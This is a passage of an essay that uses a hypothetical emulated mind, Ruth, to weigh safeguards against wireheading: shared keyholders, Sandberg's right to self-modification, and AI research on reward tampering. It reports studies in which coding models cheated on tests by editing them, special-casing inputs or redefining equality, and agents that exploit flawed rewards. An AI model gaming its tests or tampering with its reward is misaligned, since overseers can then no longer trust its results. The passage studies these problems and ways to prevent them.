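Ruth could divide the power among three keyholders and require any two to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 5% chance of abusing it and a 90% chance of approving a reasonable request, independently of the others. The chance that at least two would abuse it is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, while a reasonable request would succeed about 97% of the time. The protection would largely disappear if all three worked for the same company.

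Ruth might also manipulate her keyholders. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that deals with a similar problem. The agent tries to maximize the reward function its user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless plan, such as walking up to the user and waiting there. It gains nothing by manipulating the user, because doing so can't change what the user would have chosen under that plan. Ruth's keyholders could imitate this by basing their decision on a report she filed before she started pleading. But such an agent may ignore a real correction. Similarly, the keyholders would have to disregard anything important that Ruth's pleading revealed but the report had left out.

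### A right to change one's own mind

Some people would say that nobody else should control access to a person's reward system. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) argues that people have a right to modify themselves as they wish. He reasons that the rights to live and to seek happiness require freedom to act, which means little if others control one's body. He adds that because thinking depends on the body, freedom of thought implies "a freedom of brain activity".

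Sandberg's right is a negative one, meaning that nobody may force people to change or prevent them from changing, but nobody has to help them either. This may do little for Ruth, because if only the operators can write to her memory, they could respect her right by leaving her alone, and she would stay at 30.

Sandberg's most compelling argument is that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of medicine, and that a central authority's mistakes affect everyone under it. He imagines a health official who saves money by making disabled people accept cures, including people who have built their lives and self-image around their disability. A company with write access to a thousand copies of Ruth could make the same mistake in all of them at once. If the copies chose for themselves, their mistakes might vary more, though identical copies could all make the same one.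 The right also protects Ruth from an employer who wants to set her to 100 against her will.

People may also be cautious about changing what matters most to them. Sandberg, in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, cites a survey in which 35% to 54% of students would enhance traits such as reflexes or rote memory, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. This suggests many minds would leave their attachments alone if asked about them directly, but they might still accept a mood edit that weakens those attachments as a side effect.

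The best argument for protection is that some edits damage a person's ability to make later choices. This argument works even if nobody knows better than Ruth what makes her happy. In his later chapter, Sandberg discusses the view that the right to modify oneself comes from autonomy. If it does, the right doesn't cover changes that undermine autonomy. In his original essay, he also sets aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain" as a special case, along with mental illness. Ruth's control makes this kind of change. An article in The New Atlantis objects more broadly that morphological freedom takes liberal principles to their logical extreme, but that alone doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

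Both arguments support letting Ruth choose her own lock while she is well, including who holds the keys and when the lock expires. They conflict if she refuses any lock. A gradual return to 55 poses little threat to her autonomy, so she shouldn't need permission for it. A jump to 100 might leave her unable to want anything else, which seems enough to justify a delay and a second opinion even against her wishes. She should be able to appeal the decision to someone who doesn't profit from her work.

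### Locks compared with minds that do not want to tamper

Africa and Ting argue that preventing wireheading requires AI systems that don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. Tyler, like Everitt and colleagues, instead favours minds that don't want to tamper with those signals. Both approaches have some experimental support, but nobody has tested either on an emulation, because none exists.

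The evidence on write protection comes mostly from language models that write code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance. This worked especially well against cheating by models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognised the test's inputs or redefining a basic operation such as "equals" so that a wrong answer counted as right.

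*hacktrace* (2026) used solvable problems and a neutral prompt, again with tests that the model could not edit. It ran 125 problems 32 times each and found shortcuts in 37 of the 4,000 runs, or 0.9%. The model wrote code for particular cases in 28 of these runs and wrote in the expected outputs in the other nine. An earlier trial of 160 runs with a similar prompt had found no cheating. If runs were independent, a true rate of 0.9% would produce no cheating in 160 runs about 23% of the time, so a small test can easily make a lock seem more effective than it is.

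There is less evidence for the other locks. Metoyer's agents could get only a limited amount of reward from relief, and a second press immediately after the first gave none, yet they mostly failed to learn their task until pressing carried a large enough penalty. So capping the reward and making it fade with repeated presses were not enough for these learners, which had no prior reason to pursue the task. There seem to be no comparable tests of delays or keyholders on AI systems.

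Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tried the other approach in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a reward differs enough from what their agent expected, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains with the new experience and the other without it. The agent predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behavior by its own current values. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

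In one task, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner kept going back to the tile and moved the box down. The new agent rejected the experiences that would have taught it to do this. When collecting the bonus did not interfere with moving the box, it accepted all its experiences. Ruth similarly needs to distinguish relief that leaves her interest in her work and friends intact from relief that replaces it.

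Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. In the robot tasks, agents that stopped learning after their initial training did much worse, so locking the whole learning process would have hurt performance. The method also deals with the first press more directly than most locks do. After an hour at 100, Ruth could check whether the experience would make her neglect her friend and, if so, return to a copy saved before it. She would lose her memory of the hour along with the desire it had created.

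However, Opryshko and colleagues had to start their agents with experiences free of tampering. In the tomato-watering world, they also supplied a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. They prove that accepting an experience can't lower the agent's true performance by more than 2ε, where ε is the largest error in its estimates. But the guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could add up as they did with Gandhi's pills. The agent can also reject experiences that would correct its mistakes. If Ruth had come to believe at 30 that her friend was better off without her, she might judge a happy evening with him by that belief and discard what she had learned from it.
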